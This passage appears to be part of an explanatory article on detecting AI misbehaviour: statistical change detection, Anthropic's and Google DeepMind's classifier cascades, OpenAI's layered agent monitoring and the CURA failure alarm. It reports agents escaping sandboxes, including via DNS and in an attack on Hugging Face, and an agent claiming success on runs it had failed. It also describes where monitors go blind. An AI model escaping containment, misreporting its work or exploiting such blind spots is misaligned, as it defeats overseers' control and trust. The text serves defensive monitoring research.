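If bad steps average 5, the single threshold is faster than the CUSUM, and the extra step or two could matter if the agent is deleting files. The CUSUM is slower here only because it was designed for a different shift. A CUSUM designed for a shift to 5 would add 5x − 12.5 at each step, where x is the score, so with the same limit of 10, a single score of 4.5 would trigger it.

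The exponentially weighted average is a simpler way to accumulate evidence. It blends each new score into a running average, for example by giving the new score a weight of 10% and the old average 90%. With those weights, a score's influence halves about every seven steps. If scores normally average 0, a single glitch of 5 raises the average by 0.5, while a lasting shift to 1 eventually raises it by 1. This method doesn't require a model of bad behaviour. But a run of low scores can pull the average below its normal level, which delays the alarm if a problem then begins.

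### Betting that something is wrong

The CUSUM requires the distribution of harmless scores, which a team may not know. A newer family of tests can work with a weaker assumption, and these tests are easiest to understand as gambling.

A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the system is not behaving normally. The odds are set so that, if everything is normal, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable. The gambler's expected money then never exceeds $1, no matter when they stop. Statisticians call the gambler's money over time an e-process. A large sum is evidence that something is wrong, because the gambler would have to be very lucky to win that much if everything were normal.

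Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits the role of luck. If everything is normal:

P(the money ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as they have $100. If the chance of reaching $100 were more than 1%, their expected money would be more than $1, which the odds rule out. A monitor that raises an alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, no matter how long it runs or how often anyone checks it.

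In the running example, the gambler can bet so that their money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio, e^(x − 0.5), at each step. On harmless steps this factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. On bad steps the logarithm of the money grows by 0.5 a step on average, and $1 becomes $100 in about 10 steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other e-process has a logarithm that grows faster on average, then applies such tests to agent runs.

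The gambler can also bet without knowing either distribution. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor software that follows an object through a video. They measure the quality of the tracking in each frame on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one of their measures they set the minimum acceptable average at 0.55. At each frame they multiply the money by:

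1 + bet × (0.55 − quality)

If the expected quality is at least 0.55, the money does not grow on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. With a bet of 0.9, a frame with a quality of 0.2 multiplies the money by about 1.3. Eleven such frames, or about a third of a second of ordinary video, would turn $1 into $20, which is enough to raise an alarm under a 5% limit on false alarms. The software adjusts the bet based on recent frames, which is allowed as long as it sets the bet before it gets the next result.

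Monroy Muñoz and colleagues also smooth the quality measure with an exponentially weighted average to reduce the effect of sudden peaks, and argue that the guarantee still holds. But it holds only if the *smoothed* quality meets the minimum on average, given what came before. After one very bad frame, the next smoothed value will probably be low even if the tracker has recovered, so a bet that was fair on the raw measure may no longer be fair.

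### Conformal test martingales

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A conformal test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the order of the readings matters. If nothing has changed, the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, so the newest score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest among the scores so far.

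At each step, the monitor ranks the newest score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value, which is small if the score is unusually high. On exchangeable data, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random). The gambler might multiply their money by 1 / (2√p), which averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%.

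A team can use this test without knowing how the harmless scores are distributed. But an agent that misbehaves from its first step would also produce exchangeable scores, so the test would detect nothing unusual. The team can avoid this by starting the sequence with calibration data, harmless examples set aside in advance. The evidence also weakens if a problem goes on for long, because the bad scores join the set that new scores are ranked against. And the test raises an alarm for any change in the scores that it bets on, harmful or not.

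### "Probably never" and "rarely"

An e-process with a limit of $100 will probably never raise a false alarm. A CUSUM on normally distributed scores will eventually raise one, and its only guarantee is that false alarms will be rare. With h = 10, it would raise about seven per million harmless steps.

The stronger guarantee makes a long-running monitor slow to detect a change. In the running example, a gambler who bets everything on a shift to 1 from the start loses nearly all their money while the agent behaves well, and typically has about e^(−500) dollars left after 1,000 harmless steps. If the agent then starts to misbehave, the gambler has to win back those losses before the monitor can raise an alarm, which is the same problem Wald's test has without its lower limit.

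The gambler can instead divide the dollar into stakes and save one for each step at which the trouble might begin. The stakes can't add up to more than $1, so the later ones have to be tiny. Suppose the stake for step k is 1 / (k(k + 1)) dollars, so that the stakes for all steps add up to exactly $1. Reaching $100 then takes about 11 bad steps if the trouble starts at step 1, about 37 if it starts at step 1,000, and about 64 if it starts at step 1,000,000. The CUSUM takes about 20 whenever the trouble starts.

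Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that this is typical. If a test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay usually grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens, so the worst-case delay has no upper limit. Sensitivity falls gradually, and the loss hardly matters over a run of 50 steps. For a service that operates for years, it is usually better to limit how often false alarms occur.

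A monitor can have a long average time between false alarms and still raise many of them early. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm at step 1 or step 7. The average is four steps, but half of all runs have a false alarm at step 1. A team whose agents finish within a few dozen steps could therefore get far too many false alarms from a monitor with a long average.

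Some engineers deliberately allow extra early alarms to catch problems that exist from the start. Ramdas gives an example with the same shift from 0 to 1 and an average of 100 steps between false alarms. A rule with a low threshold for the first score catches an immediate shift at step 1 in 39% of cases, compared with 9% for a constant threshold. But it has a 10% chance of a false alarm at that step, and its worst-case delay rises from 10.8 steps to 11.5.

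### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors to bring the flexibility of betting to tests that run indefinitely. In their version, the gambler receives a new dollar at every step and immediately starts betting with it. If everything is normal, each dollar is still worth at most $1 on average, so the expected total after t steps is at most t dollars. An e-detector is any process that satisfies this limit, even when the gambler decides during the game when to stop.

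If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches b dollars, the mean time between false alarms is at least b steps. This is because the gambler has at least b dollars when the alarm sounds, and the expected total then can't exceed the expected number of steps, so the expected number of steps must be at least b.

Adding up the value of all the dollars gives a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and keeping only the most valuable one gives a version of the CUSUM test. When the team knows both distributions, these are exactly the classical tests. The betting version also works when the team knows less, for example only that harmless scores average at most 0 and lie within a certain range. The scores don't have to be independent or keep the same distribution, as long as each bet remains fair given everything that came before.

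Shin and colleagues demonstrated the test on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the team lost by at least one point per game on average before the change and that no game was decided by more than 80 points. With a limit of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The 80-point bound was very cautious, but the test adapts to how much the results actually vary.

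Such a general guarantee tends to make the limit stricter than necessary. In the running example, a limit of 22,000 guarantees an average of 22,000 steps between false alarms, but the CUSUM actually averages about 141,000. A team that can't calculate the true figure has to accept the longer delay that comes with the stricter limit. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version in that case, because the sum is never smaller than its largest part and so reaches the same limit at least as soon as the CUSUM.

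E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b. If the company in the earlier examples restarted the CUSUM with every 50-step run and set h = 10 (b ≈ 22,000), the chance of a false alarm in a harmless run would be at most 50/22,000, or 0.23%.

That is still far above the 0.0009% at which about half of the company's alarms would be real. To guarantee 0.0009%, the company would need h = 15.5, and detection would take about 31 steps. An agent that went wrong halfway through its run would usually finish before the alarm. Accumulating evidence makes a weak monitor more useful, but on short runs it can't replace a better monitor. If the company improved its monitor so that bad steps scored 2 on average, the delay would fall to about 8 steps.

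### When nobody knows what the bad behaviour looks like

All the likelihood-ratio tests above need a description of bad behaviour, and a wrong description delays detection. In the table, a CUSUM designed for a shift to 1 took 125 steps to detect a shift to 0.5, whereas one designed for 0.5 would take about 70 with the same number of false alarms.

A team can design the test for the smallest shift that matters and accept that it will be a little slow to detect larger ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe research that found this approach can outperform more adaptable tests when the permitted false-alarm rate is moderate. The test also still needs only a simple update to one number.

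A mixture covers several kinds of bad behaviour at once. The team runs one e-detector for each kind it can imagine, averages their values and applies a single limit to the average. An average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee on false alarms stays the same, whereas it would weaken if each detector raised its own alarms. A mixture takes slightly longer to raise an alarm, because one detector among five may have to reach five times the limit before the average reaches it. In the running example, this adds about three steps. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of detectors a mixture needs depends on the limit and on how far apart harmless and bad behaviour are.

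The monitor can also estimate the bad behaviour from the data, using a generalised likelihood ratio test. At every step, the test finds the starting point and size of shift that best explain the scores so far. Lorden found that when false alarms must be very rare, this test detects the shift nearly as quickly as one designed for the true shift. But it must keep and re-examine every past score, so each step takes more computation than the last.

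A window-limited test reduces computation by checking only recent starting points, such as the last 50 steps. Shin and colleagues point out that the best window depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown. With a limit of 10, a window of 50 steps is more than enough for a shift to 1, which takes about 20 steps to detect. But a shift to 0.5 adds only 0.125 a step on average, or about 6 over the whole window, so the test would detect it only after an unusually high run of scores.

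None of these methods can detect bad behaviour that leaves the scores unchanged. Adding more possibilities to a mixture can also bring back false alarms that the CUSUM avoided. If a team averages a detector for a shift to 1 with one for a shift to 5, the mixture takes only one or two steps longer to detect the smaller shift, and it can also react to a single catastrophic step. But one harmless score of 5 is then enough to raise an alarm again. The scores alone cannot separate a glitch from a disaster that lasts one step, so the team has to decide whether it would rather risk a false alarm or a missed disaster.

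## How do language-model classifiers in production keep false flags low?

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for requests that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It uses Constitutional Classifiers, which are models trained on artificial conversations based on a list of rules (a "constitution") about what is harmful. When a classifier flags a query, the system refuses to answer, so a false flag can block a chemistry student's legitimate question.

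The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's response. It refused 0.38% of production queries and required 23% more compute, which limited its use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flags 0.05% of production queries. In this version, an activation probe scores every token, and a language model examines only the conversations that score highly.

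### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers inside Claude by learned weights and adds up the results. The total is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the conversation is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, 4 means odds of about 55 to 1 that the conversation is harmful, and −4 means odds of about 55 to 1 that it is harmless.

A single flag stops the response, so if a probe judged each token separately, one misjudged token among thousands could stop a harmless response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average logit over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −4 and one odd token scores 20. Judged alone, that token would look almost certainly harmful, but the average over its window is (15 × −4 + 20) / 16, or −2.5, which still indicates harmless text. If the tokens in a harmful passage score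 4, the average rises above zero only at the ninth one, so the window delays detection by eight tokens, or about six English words.

In deployment, the probe uses an exponentially weighted average instead, because it requires storing only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores. How well this suppresses a spike depends on the weight of the newest token. With a weight of 12%, which gives the average roughly the same memory as the 16-token window, the odd token would raise the average from −4 to about −1.1. With a weight of 50%, it would raise the average to 8. An earlier Anthropic probe used a weight of 50%, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested that probe against Google DeepMind's own designs.

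### Training a probe to ignore the harmless part

In Anthropic's training data, each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about fertiliser, and only one goes on to explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe's scores towards 50% throughout the shared opening, because that opening appears once with each label. The probe would then score every harmless question about fertiliser too high.

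Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in a conversation a different weight in training. If z is the averaged logit at a position, then:

weight of the position = e^z / (sum of e^z over all positions)

If a harmful conversation has logits of −4 in the opening and 3 later on, each later position has about 1,100 times the weight of an opening position. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

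The same weights heavily penalise a confident mistake in a harmless conversation, which suits a system in which one wrong flag stops the whole response. Suppose 100 positions score −4 and one scores 3. With equal weights, the training penalty is only about 0.05, because the wrong score is averaged with a hundred correct ones. With these weights, the wrong score gets 92% of the weight and the penalty is about 2.8.

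The researchers also tried training the probe on the highest score reached so far in the conversation. This matches deployment more directly, but the probe then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training harder. This approach did worse than the weighted method, as did a version that phased it in gradually.

### What the ablations measure

Cunningham and colleagues tested how much averaging and weighting each contributed by removing one part of the probe at a time (an ablation). They set every version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT logs. They then measured how often each version failed to stop a harmful answer, using about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information.

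The probe without averaging or weighting missed the most attempts. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or much longer ones. Reading all the model's layers also helped, and the probe that did so missed about 1.4% of attempts.

These results show higher recall at a fixed rate of false flags. A team could instead raise the threshold to trade the added recall for fewer false flags, but the ablations don't measure how many fewer.

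False-positive rates can also differ widely between users even when the average is fixed. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Suppose 1% of harmless queries concern chemistry, and a classifier flags 5% of those and none of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.05%, but a chemist who asks 20 harmless chemistry questions has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding training data that better resembles production traffic and artificial examples that show where the boundary lies.

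### Why long prompts cause false alarms

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid here because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, and ordinary programming requests can look similar.

One common design, the attention probe, learns which tokens matter most. It computes an attention score and a value for each token, then averages the values, weighting each by e^(attention score). Kramár and colleagues found that these probes flag long prompts too often.

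A likely reason is that the probes were trained on short prompts. A long document contains many more harmless tokens that could get an unusually high attention score, and because the weights grow exponentially with the score, one such token can dominate the average. If one token in a 1,000-token prompt has an attention score of 10 and the rest have scores of 0, that token gets 96% of the weight.

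Long prompts can also cause misses. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same token would get only 18% of the weight, so if it were part of a real attack, the surrounding text could hide it. A threshold that works for short prompts may therefore be too high or too low for long ones. Training on long prompts would address the problem directly, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs more than tenfold.

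They instead tried replacing the weighted average with the highest value in the prompt. This stops the rest of the document from diluting an attack. But adding text can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so the chance of a false alarm still grows with prompt length.

The probe they selected calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest as its score. Suppose all tokens get equal attention, harmless values are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attack values differ only in having a mean of 2. A single harmless token exceeds a threshold of 1.5 about 7% of the time. An average of ten harmless tokens exceeds it about once in a million, while an average of ten attack tokens still exceeds it 94% of the time.

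Prompt length still matters, because even a one-in-a-million chance per window adds up over a very long one. Real windows also give less protection, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar values. If one token in the window gets nearly all the attention, the window's average is close to that token's value.

### Which harmless prompts set the threshold?

Kramár and colleagues tested for false positives on four kinds of harmless data, but they used only one of them to choose the threshold.

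| Harmless data | Used in training | Used to choose the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts unrelated to cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Short prompts that are hard to tell from attacks | Yes | No |
| Longer conversations that are hard to tell from attacks | Yes | No |
| Long prompts from ordinary traffic | No | No |

Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted sum of false positives and misses, with the most weight on false positives among the unrelated prompts. This protects the largest group of users, but the thresholds could be much less suitable for a security engineer or someone who pastes in a long log file.

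The main comparison uses the same kind of weighted error. By that measure, the best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The combined figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms or show which users get the false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on the same data can differ considerably depending on their random starting values. They trained many and selected the best. A team that retrains its probe should therefore measure the false-positive rate again, even if it hasn't changed the data or design.

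### How much can a second stage help?

In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. Suppose the first stage has a false-positive rate of 10% and a recall of 99%, the second has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 95%, and the cascade raises an alarm only if both stages flag a case. If their errors are independent:

false-positive rate = 10% × 1% = 0.1%

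recall = 99% × 95% = 94%

For the company with a million runs a day, of which 10 are unsafe, that means about 1,000 false alarms and 9.4 real ones. The second stage alone would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 9.5 unsafe runs.

But the two stages may wrongly flag the same harmless runs. If the first stage forwards every harmless run that the second would flag, the cascade's false-positive rate is 1%, and the company still gets about 10,000 false alarms a day. Recall depends much less on how the errors overlap. It is 95% if the second stage misses everything the first one misses, and 94% if the two stages miss entirely different cases.

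The cascade's false-positive rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the second stage's rate *on the harmless cases that reach it*. The first stage has already flagged those cases, so they are probably harder to classify than average. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless cases and the second wrongly flags 5% of those instead of 1%, the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. A team should therefore test the second stage on cases the first has flagged, because a test on ordinary traffic will usually underestimate the cascade's false-positive rate.

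Each added stage can also miss real events. Four stages with 95% recall each would together catch only 81% of events if their misses were independent, so teams usually set the first stage to forward far more cases than necessary.

### Anthropic's two cascades

Before adding the probe, Anthropic built a cascade from two language models. The first cost about a third as much to run as the larger second model and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second model on all traffic costs 100 units, the cascade costs about 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. The first stage is therefore 77% of the total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

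They compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Production queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rebuild of the older design | 100% | 0.073% |
| One language model that reads prompt and response together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cascade of two language models saved a lot of computing but probably prevented few false flags. Anthropic set both the single language model and the cascade's second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. If the two stages' errors had been independent, a first stage that passed on only 10% of traffic should have removed about 90% of the false flags. Instead, the two systems flagged almost the same share of production queries, 0.036% and 0.038%.

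This is only rough evidence, because the systems used different classifier models and Anthropic measured them in different weeks. The rate would also have stayed the same if most of the flags were justified. But one would expect this result if both stages make mistakes on the same harmless conversations.

The newest system uses the probe as its first stage, which adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

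The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines its logit with the language model's:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × language model logit

Out of a million queries, about 55,000 reach the language model, and the system flags about 500. A low score from the language model can outweigh a slightly suspicious probe score, but it cannot always outweigh a high one. If the threshold for the final score were 0, a probe logit of 2 and a language model logit of −6 would give −1.6, and the query would pass. With a probe logit of 8, the final score would be 1.7, and the system would flag the query even though the language model's own score strongly indicated that it was harmless.

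The combination works well partly because the probe's scores agree less with a language model's than two language models' scores agree with each other. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attempts to obtain weapons information, so it shows that the probe and the language model tend to miss different attacks. They may still flag the same harmless questions.

### What the 0.05% figure means

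The newest system flags about 40% more queries than the cascade of two language models but costs an eighth as much, so its main advantage over the cascade is its lower cost.

The newest system's flag rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower than the 0.073% Anthropic measured when it rebuilt the older design for the new paper. This comparison is imperfect because the rebuilt system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newest one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose users may ask different questions. The drop would be 87% if measured from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that figure is less comparable because it comes from an earlier study of different traffic.

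The 0.05% is also a flag rate and not a false-positive rate. It comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real traffic, and it includes justified flags. With a base rate of b, a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f:

flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Suppose recall is 95% at the flag rate of 0.05%. If 1 query in 100,000 is harmful, correct flags make up only about 0.001% of queries, so 98% of flags are false. If 1 query in 2,500 is harmful, correct flags make up 0.038% of queries, so only 24% of flags are false. We can therefore infer almost nothing about precision from the flag rate alone, but we can infer that the false-positive rate was no higher than about 0.05%.

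The newest system is unlikely to have lowered its flag rate by missing more harmful queries, because it also had the fewest serious failures per attempt when Anthropic paid people to try to defeat it. However, that comparison is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts.

### Asking for a second opinion only when the probe is unsure

The Google DeepMind cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts that score in between.

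False alarms can come from either stage. Suppose 0.05% of harmless prompts score above the upper threshold, 8% fall between the two thresholds, and the language model wrongly flags 1% of that 8%. The total false-positive rate is 0.05% + 8% × 1%, or 0.13%. The language model can't correct the probe's mistakes above the upper threshold, so a team that wants fewer false alarms may need to raise that threshold, which sends more prompts to the language model and uses more compute.

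Operators have less control over the language model's own errors, because in this cascade the model answers only yes or no and gives no score to which they could apply a stricter threshold. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions for the model, but none was significantly better.

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone when it sent 8% of prompts to the language model, although the uncertainty was large. It also missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while sending fewer than 10% of prompts to it.

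Kramár and colleagues separately report that a cascade with Flash outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. This probably describes a different setting from the one that sends Flash 8% of prompts. If those prompts are of typical length, sending 8% costs about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, whereas a fiftieth of the cost corresponds to sending about 2%.

### OpenAI's four layers

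OpenAI monitors agents, whose actions may look suspicious until someone checks what their task was. In March 2026, its system for internal coding agents used one language model to review finished sessions and send suspicious ones to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). By 29 October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it had four automated layers before the human response.

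The first, layer 0, consists of activation probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed them to catch as many risks as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Layer 1 therefore reviews at least 5% of this traffic, even if the probes raise no false alarms.

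In layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which should help it avoid flagging actions the user had permitted. Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, and all internal use of its coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to this layer. There, the review takes place at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

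If the reviewer flags something, another AI agent investigates it in layer 2. This agent can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read transcripts from other parts of the run, and write and run code in an isolated environment. An attack on a test server may look the same in a short excerpt whether or not the evaluation called for it, so this extra information can remove false alarms that rereading the excerpt would not.

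OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to stay in. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate risk. Researchers can therefore learn about a strange but harmless run without sending the security team a nuisance alarm.

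### Checking the logs before paging someone

For sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation. NDTV Profit lists network logs, system telemetry (automatic records of what the computers did) and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person.

Suppose an agent in a sandbox with no internet access writes that it has reached an outside website. A language model that reads only the transcript may reasonably conclude that the agent has escaped. If complete network logs show that nothing left the sandbox, an investigator can close the case. The agent may have opened a saved copy of the page.

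Logs don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. But they can safely cancel an alarm only if the real event would appear in them, just as a blood-pressure signal can rule out a stopped heart because a stopped heart would show up in it.

In September, during a training run, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A log of ordinary web connections might not have shown the escape, so an investigator who relied on one could have wrongly dismissed the flag.

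When paging is on, the highest-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically. For workloads that skip layer 3, the layer 2 security investigator can page people directly, so its false alarms don't go through the check against outside evidence.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running during the original evaluation. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent check of this result. The replay tests only whether the system catches a known attack, and NDTV Profit's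 account gives no false-alarm rate for any of the layers.

This kind of review takes much more computing than Anthropic's screening. Anthropic's newest system would add less than 1% to the computing required, assuming its rebuilt system added 23%, as the original did. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20%. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's language model reads only about 5.5% of queries, while OpenAI's reviews every turn of some of its longest and most sensitive agent runs.

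OpenAI also monitors some external use of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send the flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user information about the problem. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The customer then has to work out whether an alert is false.

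## Can alarms on agent runs carry a guaranteed false-alarm rate?

The AI companies in the previous section set their monitors' thresholds first and then measured how much traffic the monitors flagged. A team can instead start with a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate it will accept, and use recorded runs to find a threshold that stays within it. Several recent methods do this for agents, and some come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is narrower than it seems, largely because these methods calibrate on successful runs, and an agent can succeed at a task while doing something unsafe.

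*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored an agent that uses screenshots, clicks and typing to operate a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work such as editing spreadsheets and using a web browser. It fully solved 290 and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs and never used the command for reporting failure, so an operator relying on its reports would have missed nearly all the failures.

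### The score at each step

CURA reads the agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. It doesn't need access to the model's internal activity, and it makes no calls to a language model. At each step it computes six signals:

- how often the agent's reasoning over the last ten steps contained phrases such as "not working" or "try again", from a list of sixteen patterns fixed in advance
- how unusual the step was for its type of action, based on its duration, the change on the screen, and the amount the agent wrote and reasoned
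- how far the new screen differed from a prediction learned from successful runs
- how many tokens the agent produced
- how the agent's visits were spread over the screens it had seen
- how new the current screen was, which counts in the agent's favour because an agent that stops reaching new screens may be stuck

CURA standardises each signal by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its normal standard deviation. If normal steps average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, a step with 400 tokens contributes 2. CURA then adds the six results to get a step score S, and adds S − 0.5 to the running total W of a CUSUM.

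At a 10% budget, the alarm sounds when W reaches 16.97. If all six signals were only 0.3 standard deviations worse than normal, S would be 1.8, W would rise by 1.3 a step, and the alarm would sound at the 14th step.

This limit has to be set from recorded runs. The standard CUSUM formulas can't supply it because S is not a log-likelihood ratio. If it were, a limit of 17 would guarantee an average of at least 24 million steps between false alarms. But 19 of the 290 successful runs crossed that limit, and all 290 together contained only a few thousand steps.

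### A threshold from successful runs

Kumar and colleagues chose the limit with a method called Learn-then-Test. It uses successful runs that played no part in fitting the signals, and it needs no examples of failure. The method starts with a very strict threshold and counts how many of these calibration runs would raise an alarm. It then asks how likely so few alarms would be if the true false-alarm rate were 10%. For n runs, a budget of α and k alarms, the exact binomial probability is:

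P(k or fewer alarms) = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = 0 to k

If this probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tries the next lower one. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed.

With 100 calibration runs, a threshold that raises four alarms passes, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would raise four or fewer only 2.4% of the time. A threshold that raises five fails, because the probability of five or fewer is 5.8%. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm on at most 4% of the calibration runs, even though the budget is 10%. The difference allows for chance in a small sample. With 290 runs, the limit is 20 alarms, or 6.9%.

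Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Learn-then-Test avoids this by testing them from highest to lowest and stopping at the first failure. Lowering the threshold can only raise the false-alarm rate, so if one threshold exceeds the allowed rate, all lower ones do too. The method can select one of these thresholds only if the highest of them passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

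The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration runs, no more than 10% of future successful runs will raise an alarm. It applies to whole runs, so clustered false readings within a run don't weaken it. The calibration runs must still be independent and of the same kind as future runs.

### What CURA caught

At a 10% budget, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), a median of 31 steps before the run ended, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. Kumar and colleagues also calibrated two much simpler alarms in the same way. One is a CUSUM on the number of tokens, and the other goes off when a run reaches a certain number of steps.

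| Budget | CURA's false alarms | Failures CURA caught | Failures caught by token count | Failures caught by step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 46.5% |

These figures come from replaying each alarm on the same successful runs that set its threshold. To test CURA on new runs, the researchers randomly split the successful runs into three groups: one to fit the signals, one to choose the threshold and one to measure false alarms. They repeated this 200 times. At a 10% budget, CURA caught 41% of failures on average, with false alarms on 5.6% of the unseen successes. The paper therefore reports both 42.3%, from the replay, and 0.41, from the random splits. The lower figure is the better estimate of how CURA would perform on new runs.

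The paper's main comparison, 0.41 for CURA against 0.34 for the token count, therefore compares CURA's average over new splits with the token count's replay result. This slightly understates CURA's advantage. On matching replays, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures and the token count caught 24, a modest difference for which the researchers report no significance test. The gap grows to 16 failures at a 20% budget, where CURA caught 43 and the token count 27, but is only one failure at 5%.

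Once a run is over, its total token count identifies failure nearly as well as a score that combines eight signals. Kumar and colleagues measured how often each would rank a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. The combined score did so 82.8% of the time and the token count 80.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The token count does well because failed runs were, on average, 2.4 times as long as successful ones. But the final length isn't available while a run is in progress, and the other signals are more useful then.

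CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. Many of the failures it missed were short runs in which the agent did the wrong thing without hesitation and then reported success.

### Starting from another model's scores

Many teams already have a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's work by how likely the run is to succeed. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al.) uses the e-processes described earlier to turn these scores into an alarm with a limit on its false-alarm rate.

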